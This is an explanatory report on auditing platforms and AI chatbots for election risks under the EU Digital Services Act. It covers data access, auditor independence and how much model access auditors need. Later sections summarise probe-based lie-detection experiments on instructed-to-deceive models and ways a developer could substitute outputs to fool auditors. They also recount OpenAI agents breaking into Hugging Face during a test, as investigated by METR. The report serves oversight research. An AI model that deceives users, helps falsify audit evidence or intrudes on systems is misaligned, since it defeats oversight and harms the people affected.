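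FTI also got some things wrong. It found that X complied with the duty to keep an advertising repository and mostly suggested making it easier to search. But according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*, the Commission had already told X in July 2024 that it appeared to be breaching advertising transparency rules. Election audits rely on the same repository to find banned political ads.

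Albert argues that X replaced FTI with an auditor, BDO, that it could expect to stay silent. There is no direct evidence of X's motive, and companies can have ordinary reasons for changing auditors. But among the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and BDO's silence was easy to predict from its industry group's advice. Companies do not always replace an auditor that gives them a bad opinion. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in two consecutive years (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

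### Why auditors withhold conclusions

A disclaimer of opinion is an auditor's statement that it gives no conclusion on a point. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommended such disclaimers in a position paper. According to Albert, the group advised auditors to use them in many cases where the Commission is already investigating the duty in question. In the first round, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress received disclaimers on systemic risk. For Facebook, EY skipped 14 provisions in total. KPMG (2026) reports that investigations still constrained overall conclusions in the second round.

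The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen, which could change their conclusion. BDO added that it lacked documents explaining why the Commission had opened its proceedings and what criteria it was using. The worry is reasonable because a regulator can obtain documents that an auditor doesn't know exist. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them, as it did with FTI's conclusion on the advertising repository.

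Daniel Holznagel, writing for the DSA Observatory, argues that the law does not allow these gaps. Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance, and nothing in it explicitly lets them skip a duty that is under investigation. He also considers defences the auditors might have raised. Sensitive information can justify redacting the public report, but the auditor must still carry out the audit. A company's failure to cooperate might excuse a gap, but EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. Companies have only a very limited right against self-incrimination, and he thinks it would only prevent the information from being used to fine them.

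The text gives the auditors some support, since it requires them to explain any missing conclusion and so evidently allows for some to be missing. But the rules require only reasonable assurance, and an auditor can never rule out that someone else holds contrary evidence. Holznagel also thinks that the opening of an investigation should give the auditor "reasonable doubts" about compliance, which under the rules call for more testing.

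FTI handled the overlap by stating that its report was without prejudice to the Commission's proceedings, and then giving its conclusions. That seems better than withholding them, and Holznagel's reading of the law is more convincing. But the Commission had not formally addressed the question when Albert wrote. An investigation can last for years, and appeals can add more. If auditors keep withholding conclusions throughout, a company will escape audit on the duties it is most suspected of breaching.

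### Remedies and what they cost

Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board for AI auditors, modeled on the one the United States created in 2002 after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to stop the energy company Enron from overstating its profits. An AI board could certify auditors and discipline those who break its rules, while companies still chose from the approved list. It could also assign the auditor itself. Evidence from finance supports at least certification and inspection. Auditors whom the American board could inspect did better work than those it could not, and its inspections drove some poor auditors out of the market.

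Such a board would need staff who understand recommender systems, and technology companies want to hire the same people. Whoever appointed its members would gain some influence over who examines political speech. Sanctions can also take years. Britain's accounting regulator fined Deloitte £6.05 million in October 2026 over audits for the financial years 2016 to 2020 (Umesh, 2026, *FRC fines Deloitte £6.05m over Go-Ahead Group audit lapses*). A similar delay after a poor election audit could last longer than a parliamentary term. National regulators can already require auditors to provide information about suspected breaches, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*.

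Compulsory rotation is meant to stop auditors from getting too comfortable with a client. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. The evidence from accounting is weaker. One study of changes in the lead audit partner found few benefits, apart from more corrections to published accounts in the first two years. A new auditor also has to learn a platform's data systems, which could take up much of a yearly audit. The Act's ten-year limit will not force any auditor out before 2033. A shorter limit would not have helped with X, where the change of auditor was the problem. A fixed term of, say, four years would protect a critical auditor only if the company could neither end it early nor choose the successor.

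The best evidence on protecting auditors' independence supports changing who pays them. In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they audited. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so payment may not explain the whole gain. Emissions testing also shows the risk of relying on clients for income, because car owners tend to stop using stations that fail their cars. A levy on the platforms could pay for a fund at no cost to taxpayers, but the EU would have to amend Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. Someone would also have to set the auditors' fees, and skilled firms would turn down the work if these were too low.

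A fund would not stop an auditor from hoping to sell the company other services. BDO disclosed that it also provides X with other assurance work and "related permissible professional services", though none related to the subject of the audit. One study found that financial auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later. The Act could ban all such sales, but this would shrink an already small pool of auditors, because the large accounting firms sell tax and consulting services to many of the same companies.

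Uninvited auditors mainly need protection from lawsuits. Researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist demand while studying how Facebook delivers ads, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Legal immunity for good-faith audits would let such work continue. But a tool that records a volunteer's feed also records posts by friends who never agreed to take part, and a campaign consultant might claim to be an auditor in order to harvest data. Raji and colleagues would therefore tie protection to professional standards, so that an auditor who sold the data to a competitor or neglected security could lose their credentials.

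Limits on confidentiality clauses would let readers see what an auditor had agreed to. In the published report on X, the page for BDO's contract is blank except for the word "confidential". EY's contract with Meta is public, which is how Holznagel learned that EY had agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Companies would object that openness exposes trade secrets, and they might tell their auditors less. They already have some reason to worry about leaks. *ASIC finds 35 audit complaints at Australia's Big Four* (Umesh, 2026) reports that Australia's financial regulator identified 35 internal complaints at the country's four largest audit firms about possible audit misconduct and misuse of client information. One compromise would be to follow the American accounting board, which keeps defects at an audit firm secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months. The period would have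 to be much shorter for election risks, because a campaign is over in weeks.

Several of these remedies would require changing the Act, which the Commission is now reviewing. The Commission opened a six-week comment period on 4 December 2026, and the review will cover the role of outside groups in enforcement, according to Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*.

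### What to check in a published audit

A reader can answer most of these questions from the audit report, the company's reply to it and the previous year's versions of both.

- What else does the audit firm sell to the company? Its declaration of interests should list this.
- Is the contract public, and does it leave the interpretation of the law to the company?
- Who did the audit the year before, and did the company change auditors after a negative opinion?
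- Which duties received no conclusion? For elections, Articles 34 and 35 matter most. The overall label is little help, since KPMG counted 19 services with a negative one in the second round.
- Did the company withhold anything from the auditor as privileged?
- Did the auditor consult anyone outside the company, such as election experts or local civil society groups?
- Which of the previous year's recommendations did the company refuse, and why?

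## Obtaining data from platforms and AI companies

FTI had a legal right to all the data it needed from X, but it did not receive some documents because X said they were privileged. Researchers and journalists have weaker rights to data. Most of the records that would settle a dispute about an election exist only on the company's servers, so the data an auditor can obtain limits how good the audit can be.

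### Records an election audit needs

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure logs: what the service showed each user, and when | How many people saw a false polling date, or each party's posts | Why the service showed it, and whether anyone believed it |
| Ranking signals: the predictions and weights behind a feed's order | Whether expected replies pushed a post upward | How many people saw the post |
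| Experiment results: trials of a new feature on some users | What a design change did to the spread of political posts | Effects the company did not measure |
| Moderation decisions | Whether similar posts by rival parties got the same treatment | Rule-breaking posts that nobody noticed |
| Advertising data: buyer, price, targeting, audience | Who paid to reach which voters | Political ads the company failed to recognise, if the search relies on its labels |
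| Chatbot conversation samples | What voters really ask, and what they are told | Answers to questions nobody in the sample asked |
| System instructions: the standing text a chatbot receives before each conversation | Whether the company told the model how to treat parties or candidates | Any lean the model acquired in training |
| Version history | Which software was running on a given day | What a change did to users |

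These records are most useful together. Suppose the exposure logs show that views of one party's posts doubled on 3 March. The posts may have attracted more interest that week for reasons unrelated to the platform. But if the version history shows that engineers raised the weight given to replies on 2 March, and an earlier trial of that change had increased the same party's reach by 90 percent, the change is a much better explanation.

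The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which governs access to non-public data, gives many of these records as examples of what researchers can request. Its examples include individual exposure histories, data used to personalise recommendations, the results of feature tests, advertising prices and changelogs of moderation systems. The list is illustrative and does not mention chatbot conversations or system instructions.

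Companies may still dispute what counts as data. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that the Digital Services Act never defines the word. Companies tend to read it as ready-made sets of anonymised totals, which would exclude an internal memo on how moderators should handle candidates' posts.

### The appointed auditor

The auditor hired under Article 37 has the strongest access rights. Before the audit begins, the company must hand over a description of its internal controls, its past measurements and an explanation of its algorithms and data sources. The two sides also sign an agreement that names contact points for data requests and sets a procedure for disputes. The European Commission's audit rules then allow the auditor to request documents, personal data, test environments and interviews with staff, including subcontractors' staff.

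The company must respond "without undue delay", but the rules set no deadline in days. They also list no grounds for refusing data that the audit needs, so a reluctant company is more likely to argue that a particular file is unnecessary or, like X, that it is privileged. The auditor can then only record the gap in its report or reach a negative conclusion.

An auditor can also fail, less visibly, by asking for too little data. An auditor who relies on the company's own description of its systems will not ask about a ranking experiment that the description omits. It would help if auditors kept a dated log of every request and reply and published the refusals.

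### Vetted researchers

To get non-public data under Article 40(4), researchers first have to satisfy a regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the data and the period requested are necessary and proportionate
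- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
- publish their results free of charge

Researchers can apply for data through the regulator in their own country or directly to the one in the country where the platform is established. The latter makes the decision and is usually the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated when Coimisiún na Meán (2025) surveyed researchers about their needs.

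If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information such as trade secrets. According to the European Commission, commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal, though they can change how researchers get access. The company can also propose mediation, which has a time limit and does not bind the regulator. The law firm Matheson (2026) notes that the regulator can withdraw access at any time.

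In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications, their team's request for TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election. Paid influencers and political live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost in that election. The team wanted public posts that TikTok's research tools did not deliver reliably, and non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. They were refused on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, on the grounds that they had failed five of the seven conditions.

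The academics blame themselves for part of their failure to get through the vetting procedure. They worked full time at universities but failed to prove it, because they had sent documents in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. They had also expected something like a grant application, but this was a legal procedure under Irish law, for which they in practice needed help from a university's lawyers and security staff. Stricter vetting is reasonable for data this sensitive. But if full-time academics, two of whom had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, could not get through it, a small election-monitoring group has little chance.

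Nobody else had done much better by September 2026. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained data, as Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported. In mid-September Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS said that regulators had still approved none, in a talk summarised by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. (Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that month that the group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. It had applied, but on Weller's account it can't have had approval.)

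Applicants also have to specify data they have never seen, a problem that Tech Policy Press calls the "data standoff". Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller found these superficial so far. The vetted route is currently too slow for monitoring an election in progress, though researchers can use it to study past ones.

### Public data and the fine on X

Researchers apply directly to the company under Article 40(12) for data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. They do not need to hold a university position or live in the EU. X broke its duty under this provision, and the Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that €40 million of the fine was for obstructing researchers. It draws on a partly redacted copy of the decision that a committee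 of the US House of Representatives published.

For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 percent of applications. Three employees handled the applications part-time. X sometimes left applicants without an answer for more than a month, while requiring them to answer its questions within two weeks. It would also ask for more detail on one point and then reject the application on another.

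X's reasons for refusing data access would have ruled out a lot of election research. X turned away applicants from outside the EU and wanted projects to deal "directly and exclusively" with risks in the Union. A study comparing covert influence campaigns in EU and non-EU countries would not have qualified. The Commission rejected X's reading of the rules because research on elections elsewhere can help explain how the same actors target European ones.

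The European Commission says it has opened several proceedings over researchers' access to public data and accepted binding commitments from AliExpress. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome.

X rejects about three quarters of applications for data access, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to figures relayed by Bruns. Approved applicants may still get poor data, though, and Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

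### Access without a regulator

Before the Act, researchers who wanted inside access usually had to negotiate a contract with the company, which could take any length of time, and the company could refuse for any reason. A willing company can allow experiments that outsiders could not arrange, such as those Meta ran with academics around the 2020 American election. But it also chooses which questions to allow and when to stop. Meta has since shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to track public posts on Facebook.

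Data donation lets researchers obtain users' data without the company's consent. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and companies have few grounds for refusing. They must normally provide the copy within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. A volunteer downloads the file, software on her computer removes everything the study does not need, and she sends the rest to the researchers. The main weakness is that volunteers differ from other voters. For example, people who distrust researchers rarely donate.

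Donated samples also shrink quickly when researchers filter them by topic. If 500 people each donate 200 chatbot conversations and 1 percent of these concern voting, the researchers have 1,000 relevant conversations, and a few donors who often discuss politics may have supplied half of them.

Scraping means using software to collect data from public pages without the platform's permission. Researchers can start without waiting, but the platform may block the software or sue. The X decision gives European researchers some protection. As Marsh and Seiling explain, the Commission found that a contractual ban on scraping contradicts Article 40(12), and that eligible researchers need not ask first because asking could cause undue delay. They must still protect personal data, and if X blocks them, they have to show that they qualify. The decision is addressed only to X, so researchers can cite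 it to other companies, but those companies may not accept it. Scraping also misses posts that disappear before the software collects them, and it cannot show how many people saw the posts it does collect.

### Conversations with ChatGPT

Article 40 will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that researchers without vetted status will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on its interface. That will be very little, because a conversation is normally visible only to the user having it. Researchers can learn a good deal about a social network from public posts, but to study a chatbot they will depend almost entirely on vetted access, data donated by users and their own test questions.

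The vetted route will be too slow for the French presidential election. An application filed on 4 January 2027 could wait until the end of April for the Irish regulator's decision, and OpenAI could then ask for changes. OpenAI might also argue that conversations without a web search fall outside its designation. OpenAI's appointed auditor will not need vetting and can ask for conversations as soon as the audit starts. The auditor should request them during the campaign, because users can delete their conversations.

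Even auditors with access would find it hard to identify the right conversations. If 1 percent of conversations concern voting, a random sample would need about 30,000 conversations to yield the 299 voting answers required for a 1 percent error limit. The rest would concern other matters, such as a divorce or a rash. OpenAI could instead filter for election topics and share only the matches. But a filter may miss a conversation in which a user asks whether it is too late to send off "that form", and the auditor would not know how many relevant conversations it had missed.

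One solution is to let the auditor read a random sample of what the filter discarded. If 1 percent of all conversations are about voting, and four in a sample of 1,000 discarded ones are too, the filter has missed roughly 40 percent of the relevant material. An estimate based on four conversations is rough, but it would be enough to show that the filter needs work.

### Objections and safeguards

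Privacy is the companies' best objection to sharing data. An exposure log can reveal which political videos someone watched and when, and a few such records may identify a person even without a name. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app and used the data for political advertising. According to Bruns, Weller replied that the platforms that call researchers untrustworthy regularly sell the same data. For example, anyone could pay X $5,000 a month for the access it withheld from researchers. But this reply addresses only data that are for sale, not private conversations.

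Companies also fear exposing trade secrets and helping people manipulate the ranking. The second fear is well founded during a campaign, when operators of fake accounts would want to know how much a reply raises a post's ranking. An auditor can usually report that replies count for much more than likes without publishing the exact weights.

A government or party could misuse exposure data to find out who follows its opponents. Applicants for vetted access must disclose their funding, but none of the seven conditions explicitly requires them to be independent of parties and governments, which seems a serious omission. Critics also say officials will use data access to police speech. The House committee presented the decision on X as "the EU's full secret censorship decision", although the part on researchers concerns posts that were already public.

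Secure rooms lose the least information of any safeguard. The data stay in a physical or virtual environment run by the company or a third party, and researchers work on them there. The European Commission lets regulators require secure rooms, and says companies should not restrict the researchers' software unless the approved conditions do so. Other scholars have no copy of the data to check the results against, which worries Goanta and Iamnitchi.

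Aggregated data protect individuals better but can hide the groups an election audit most needs to examine. If a company releases figures only for groups of at least 100 users, speakers of a minority language may be missing from the data for every small district. Anonymised text has a similar problem. In July 2026 the Commission decided how Google must share anonymised search data with rivals, including some chatbots, under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Google had complained of "dangerously ineffective privacy protections", according to MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*. But *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's preferred approach would have removed more than 90 percent of unique queries. That could include questions about one village's polling station, which few people type.

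The Commission dropped the idea of filtering queries by how often people typed them and turned to rules based on query length and the entities mentioned. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* calls this a meaningful improvement that still leaves weaknesses. A length rule would work poorly for chatbots, because their users often write whole paragraphs.

In a third arrangement, the auditor writes a query, and the company runs it on the full data and returns only the totals. No personal records leave the company, but the auditor cannot check whether the query was run on all the data. When auditors need individual records, a secure room run by a third party seems the best compromise, with aggregated figures used for publication.

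### Checking that the data are complete

The audit rules count any omission as a misstatement, deliberate or not, including omissions in the test environment that the company provides. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audit reports of 19 services and found significant discrepancies in transparency practices, so auditors should often have the reasonable doubts that call for more testing.

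The simplest check is to compare totals. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a data set it had supplied to outside researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not estimate. An Italian researcher had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. An auditor can likewise compare moderation logs with the company's public reports, and advertising records with its ad repository. Matching figures do not prove that the data are complete, since both may come from the same faulty count. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the synthetic content on the platform, and an auditor could not find out from totals of TikTok's own labels.

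Records from outside the company are a stronger test of whether its log is complete. Suppose donors have given the auditor 299 exposure records that should appear in the log. If 1 percent of all records were missing at random, the chance of finding all 299 would be just under 5 percent. This test will miss an omission that affects only one group unless the donors include members of that group. The auditor can also post from its own test accounts and look for those posts in the log, provided the company does not know which accounts belong to the auditor.

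Auditors should also look for missing days and gaps in numbered records, and ask engineers which tables feed the extract. Where possible, they should draw the sample themselves from the live system. The audit rules forbid the company to interfere with sampling, but an auditor who accepts a finished file cannot tell whether it did. The Google case suggests that regulators can easily overlook this problem. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) describes a complaint by the search engine DuckDuckGo that rivals licensing the search data must pass external audits, while nobody outside Google checks the filter figures it reports.

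None of these checks can recover records the company never stored or has already deleted. If a platform keeps exposure logs for 90 days and the auditor asks for them four months after the vote, the campaign logs will already have been deleted. The auditor should therefore get the company to agree in writing, before the campaign starts, which records it will keep and for how long.

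## How much access to the model an auditor needs

Auditors can use logs and version histories to see what a system did during a campaign. They need access to the model itself to test how a chatbot would answer questions that no voter has asked yet, or to check the logs against the model that supposedly produced them. Companies resist giving more access than they have to.

### What each level of access shows

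Suppose a voter asks a chatbot which party would do most for tenants, and it names one. An auditor with black-box access can read that answer and ask the question a thousand more times. Most third-party evaluators currently have only this level of access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An auditor who can also see the probabilities the model assigned to each party can tell whether it was split 51 to 49 between two parties or 95 to 5, which a single answer does not reveal.

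Many chatbots also generate reasoning before they answer, and the company may not disclose the raw text. That text can contain things the answer leaves out, such as a guess about the voter's politics.

The model processes text in layers. Each layer produces lists of numbers, called activations, which the model computes anew for every question, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. An auditor with access to the activations can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them that accompany, for example, false statements. An auditor with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company observing, or retrain it to see what changes. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to the material around the model, such as code, documentation, data and the company's own test results.

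| Access | Election question it can help settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often does the chatbot give a wrong voting deadline? | Why it does so |
| Probabilities | Was the choice between two parties close? | Where the preference came from |
| Raw reasoning | Does the text before the answer mention the user's likely politics? | Whether that text covers everything that shaped the answer |
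| Activations | Does this answer belong to the question the company says it does? | What the patterns mean on unfamiliar questions |
| Weights | Could this model have produced the logged answers? | Whether voters get the same model with the same instructions |
| Training data | Did human raters prefer answers friendly to one party? | How far that changed the model |
| Documents and code | Did the company know about an error before polling day? | Whether the file is complete |

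Researchers don't always mean the same thing by the names of these levels. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means access to logs, the instructions in force and records of the tools a system used, but not to the model's internals. Other researchers use the term for access to output probabilities. "Grey-box access" in a contract could therefore mean either, so an auditor should name the specific items it wants.

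Deep technical access to a model doesn't reveal all of its behaviour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never comes up in controlled tests. Some companies, including the makers of Qwen and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so anyone can examine them, but a chatbot built on one of these models may behave differently because of the instructions added to it.

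### The argument since 2024

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The answers an auditor gets by querying a system certainly come from that system, whereas a design document may describe something the company never built. The same test also works on different models and is cheap enough to repeat throughout the year.

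In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor limited to a model's inputs and outputs can miss what is needed to test a developer's claims, according to the summary of this line of work in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026). Cen and Alur agree with much of this, and think black-box tests cannot establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

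To decide how much further access an audit needs, Cen and Alur suggest treating the audit as a statistical test structured like a trial. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the chatbot refuses requests about all parties equally often, and fixes in advance an acceptable risk of wrongly rejecting it. The auditor can then calculate the evidence needed to overturn the presumption, which must come from whoever wants to overturn it. A law that presumed unequal treatment until the company disproved it would therefore give the company a reason to grant more access.

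Later experiments had mixed results on how much extra access helps. In one, a team with a model's weights and training data found an aim that researchers had planted in the model, while a team limited to outputs did not. In another, deception detectors that used a model's internals only slightly outperformed those that did not. *White Box Evidence Packages* warns that access does not guarantee usable evidence, because a report can cite internal readings from a different case.

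### What Goyal, Cen and Ho measured

These experiments mostly compared more access with less. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) varied access, data and computing power together to see how far an auditor can substitute one for another.

Their simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network that received the information available at a given level of access and returned a verdict. The lowest level provided only the model's output. The next added its raw score or word probabilities, and further levels added hidden layers one at a time, working inward from the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They ran each combination 64 times, varying the data and the probe's random starting point, and drew curves through the combinations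 that performed equally well.

Two of the three tasks use a score called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUROC is not the percentage of correct verdicts, which also depends on how common lies are and how suspicious a reply must look before the auditor flags it.

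#### A gap between groups

The first task was to estimate how differently a system treats two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes) whose average predictions differed between the groups by varying amounts. The probe had to estimate each difference using 4 to 100 queries.

More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone.

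#### A falsified response

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers. They made the fraud hard to spot by choosing, for each query, the most similar input for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

A probe given only the prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, plausibly because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. Together, these gains raised the average to only about 0.69, though this includes probes with very little data or very few parameters. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

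#### A lie

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four large language models with published weights and between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Some transcripts came from models instructed to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model got a statement wrong under these instructions but right without them. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

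| Average AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A hundred transcripts with one layer did slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without any. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

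The averages combine models with very different results. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when it used only the text of the reply, so an access rule calibrated on one model could be wrong for another. Mistral was also the only model where extra data could make up for missing layers.

The researchers then tried the same probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, such as a model denying that it knows an answer. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer than it does in neutral conditions, Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, possibly because the probes had learned quirks of the instructed lies.

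#### How far the results reach

Two of the three tasks used synthetic classifiers with five input features each, which are far simpler than a commercial chatbot. None of the tasks was political. The deepest access tested was to activations, so the experiment did not measure what access to weights, training data or documents would add. The researchers also knew the right answers and could train their probes on them, which an auditor of a proprietary model rarely can.

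The scores may understate what an auditor could achieve with the same access, because a better method might get more out of it. They may also overstate what an auditor would typically achieve, since the study's curves use the best of the 64 runs.

### Three election questions

Goyal and colleagues did not study elections, so what follows is inference from their results.

**Does the chatbot treat parties unequally?** This resembles the first task because the auditor compares refusal rates on requests that differ only in the party's name. If the chatbot refuses about 10 percent of requests, testing 100 per party leaves a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the gap between two parties, and testing 2,500 per party reduces it to under 2 points. Access to activations would do little to narrow the margin, though it might help explain a gap the auditor had already found. An auditor with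 limited bargaining power should therefore ask for a high query limit and notice of any change of model, and give up access to the internals if necessary. The tests should run on the product that voters use, because a version supplied for developers may lack that product's instructions and web search.

**Did the company supply real outputs?** If a company hands over a file of answers that it says its chatbot gave during the campaign, and the auditor can only read the file, the result of 0.50 is a serious warning that substituted answers could go undetected. A written answer carries more information than a yes-or-no prediction, so the auditor might notice a careless substitution, but a company that wanted to cheat would pick plausible replacements.

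Activations recorded with each answer would help, since many layers are harder to fake than one output, though the auditor would need to check that they are consistent across many samples. With a copy of the weights, the auditor could calculate how probable each logged answer was under that model. The easiest check is to put the same questions to the chatbot outside the experiment, from ordinary accounts on the same days. If 2 percent of 500 logged answers are refusals, against 9 percent of 500 collected independently, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor should then ask whether the company recorded a change of version or instructions between the two samples.

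**Is the model deceiving users?** An auditor can test for this using only the model's outputs. The auditor should first check the answers against the facts, because a wrong polling date harms a voter whether or not the model internally represents the correct one. To distinguish a lie from ignorance, the auditor can ask the same question in a neutral setting. If the chatbot correctly describes a candidate's conviction there, but tells a user who seems to support the candidate that it has no record of one, ignorance is unlikely to explain the second answer.

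Access to the model's internals becomes useful when there are too many answers to check by hand, and access to one layer would probably provide most of the benefit. But a probe trained on instructed lies may fail on a chatbot that nobody told to lie. If 100 of 10,000 political answers are lies, a threshold that catches half the lies would flag 50 of them. Assuming the suspicion scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 would also flag about 18 honest answers, while one with an AUROC of 0.67 would flag about 2,600. The auditor should treat flags as leads, and should leave at least one kind of political lie out of the probe's training data to see how far its performance falls.

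### The terms of METR's investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let the independent evaluator METR examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the access an outside evaluator obtained by negotiation, although the case did not involve elections.

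Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked on seven agreed questions, one of them included at OpenAI's request. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The researchers could not query the main model involved, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

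METR's team could request data but could not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems. The first plan allowed two days, and the early work relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts found through a broader search. METR then drew 100 random messages from the board where the agents had communicated and traced them back to the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. An election auditor could test a company's sample of chatbot conversations in the same way if it had an independent set of conversations to trace.

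OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could describe these terms and say when a redaction mattered, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to have them read transcripts that were too long for three people to get through. The main model it used for this had taken part in the attack, and its summaries often repeated the agents' point of view uncritically.

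METR also acknowledged that its researchers knew a report that was too uncomfortable might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls on drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI's cooperation. But an evaluator that depends on companies for future access has a reason to soften its reports, even if it isn't paid.

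OpenAI could not limit an auditor appointed under the Digital Services Act to seven questions of this kind, but a university team or an election-monitoring group would have to negotiate for access much as METR did.

### Embedded evaluators or outsiders

Embedded evaluators are outside staff who work within an AI company for weeks or months and can see things it does not release. Apollo Research, an evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late to catch trouble that starts earlier in development, as the Hugging Face incident did. It adds that much of the risk lies in a company's procedures, which questioning a chatbot cannot reveal. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about procedures applies to elections too. Only someone with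 inside access can check whether staff tested a new version on voting questions before releasing it in the last week of a campaign.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* relied on a compromise between access and confidentiality. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and later decided which non-public information it could disclose.

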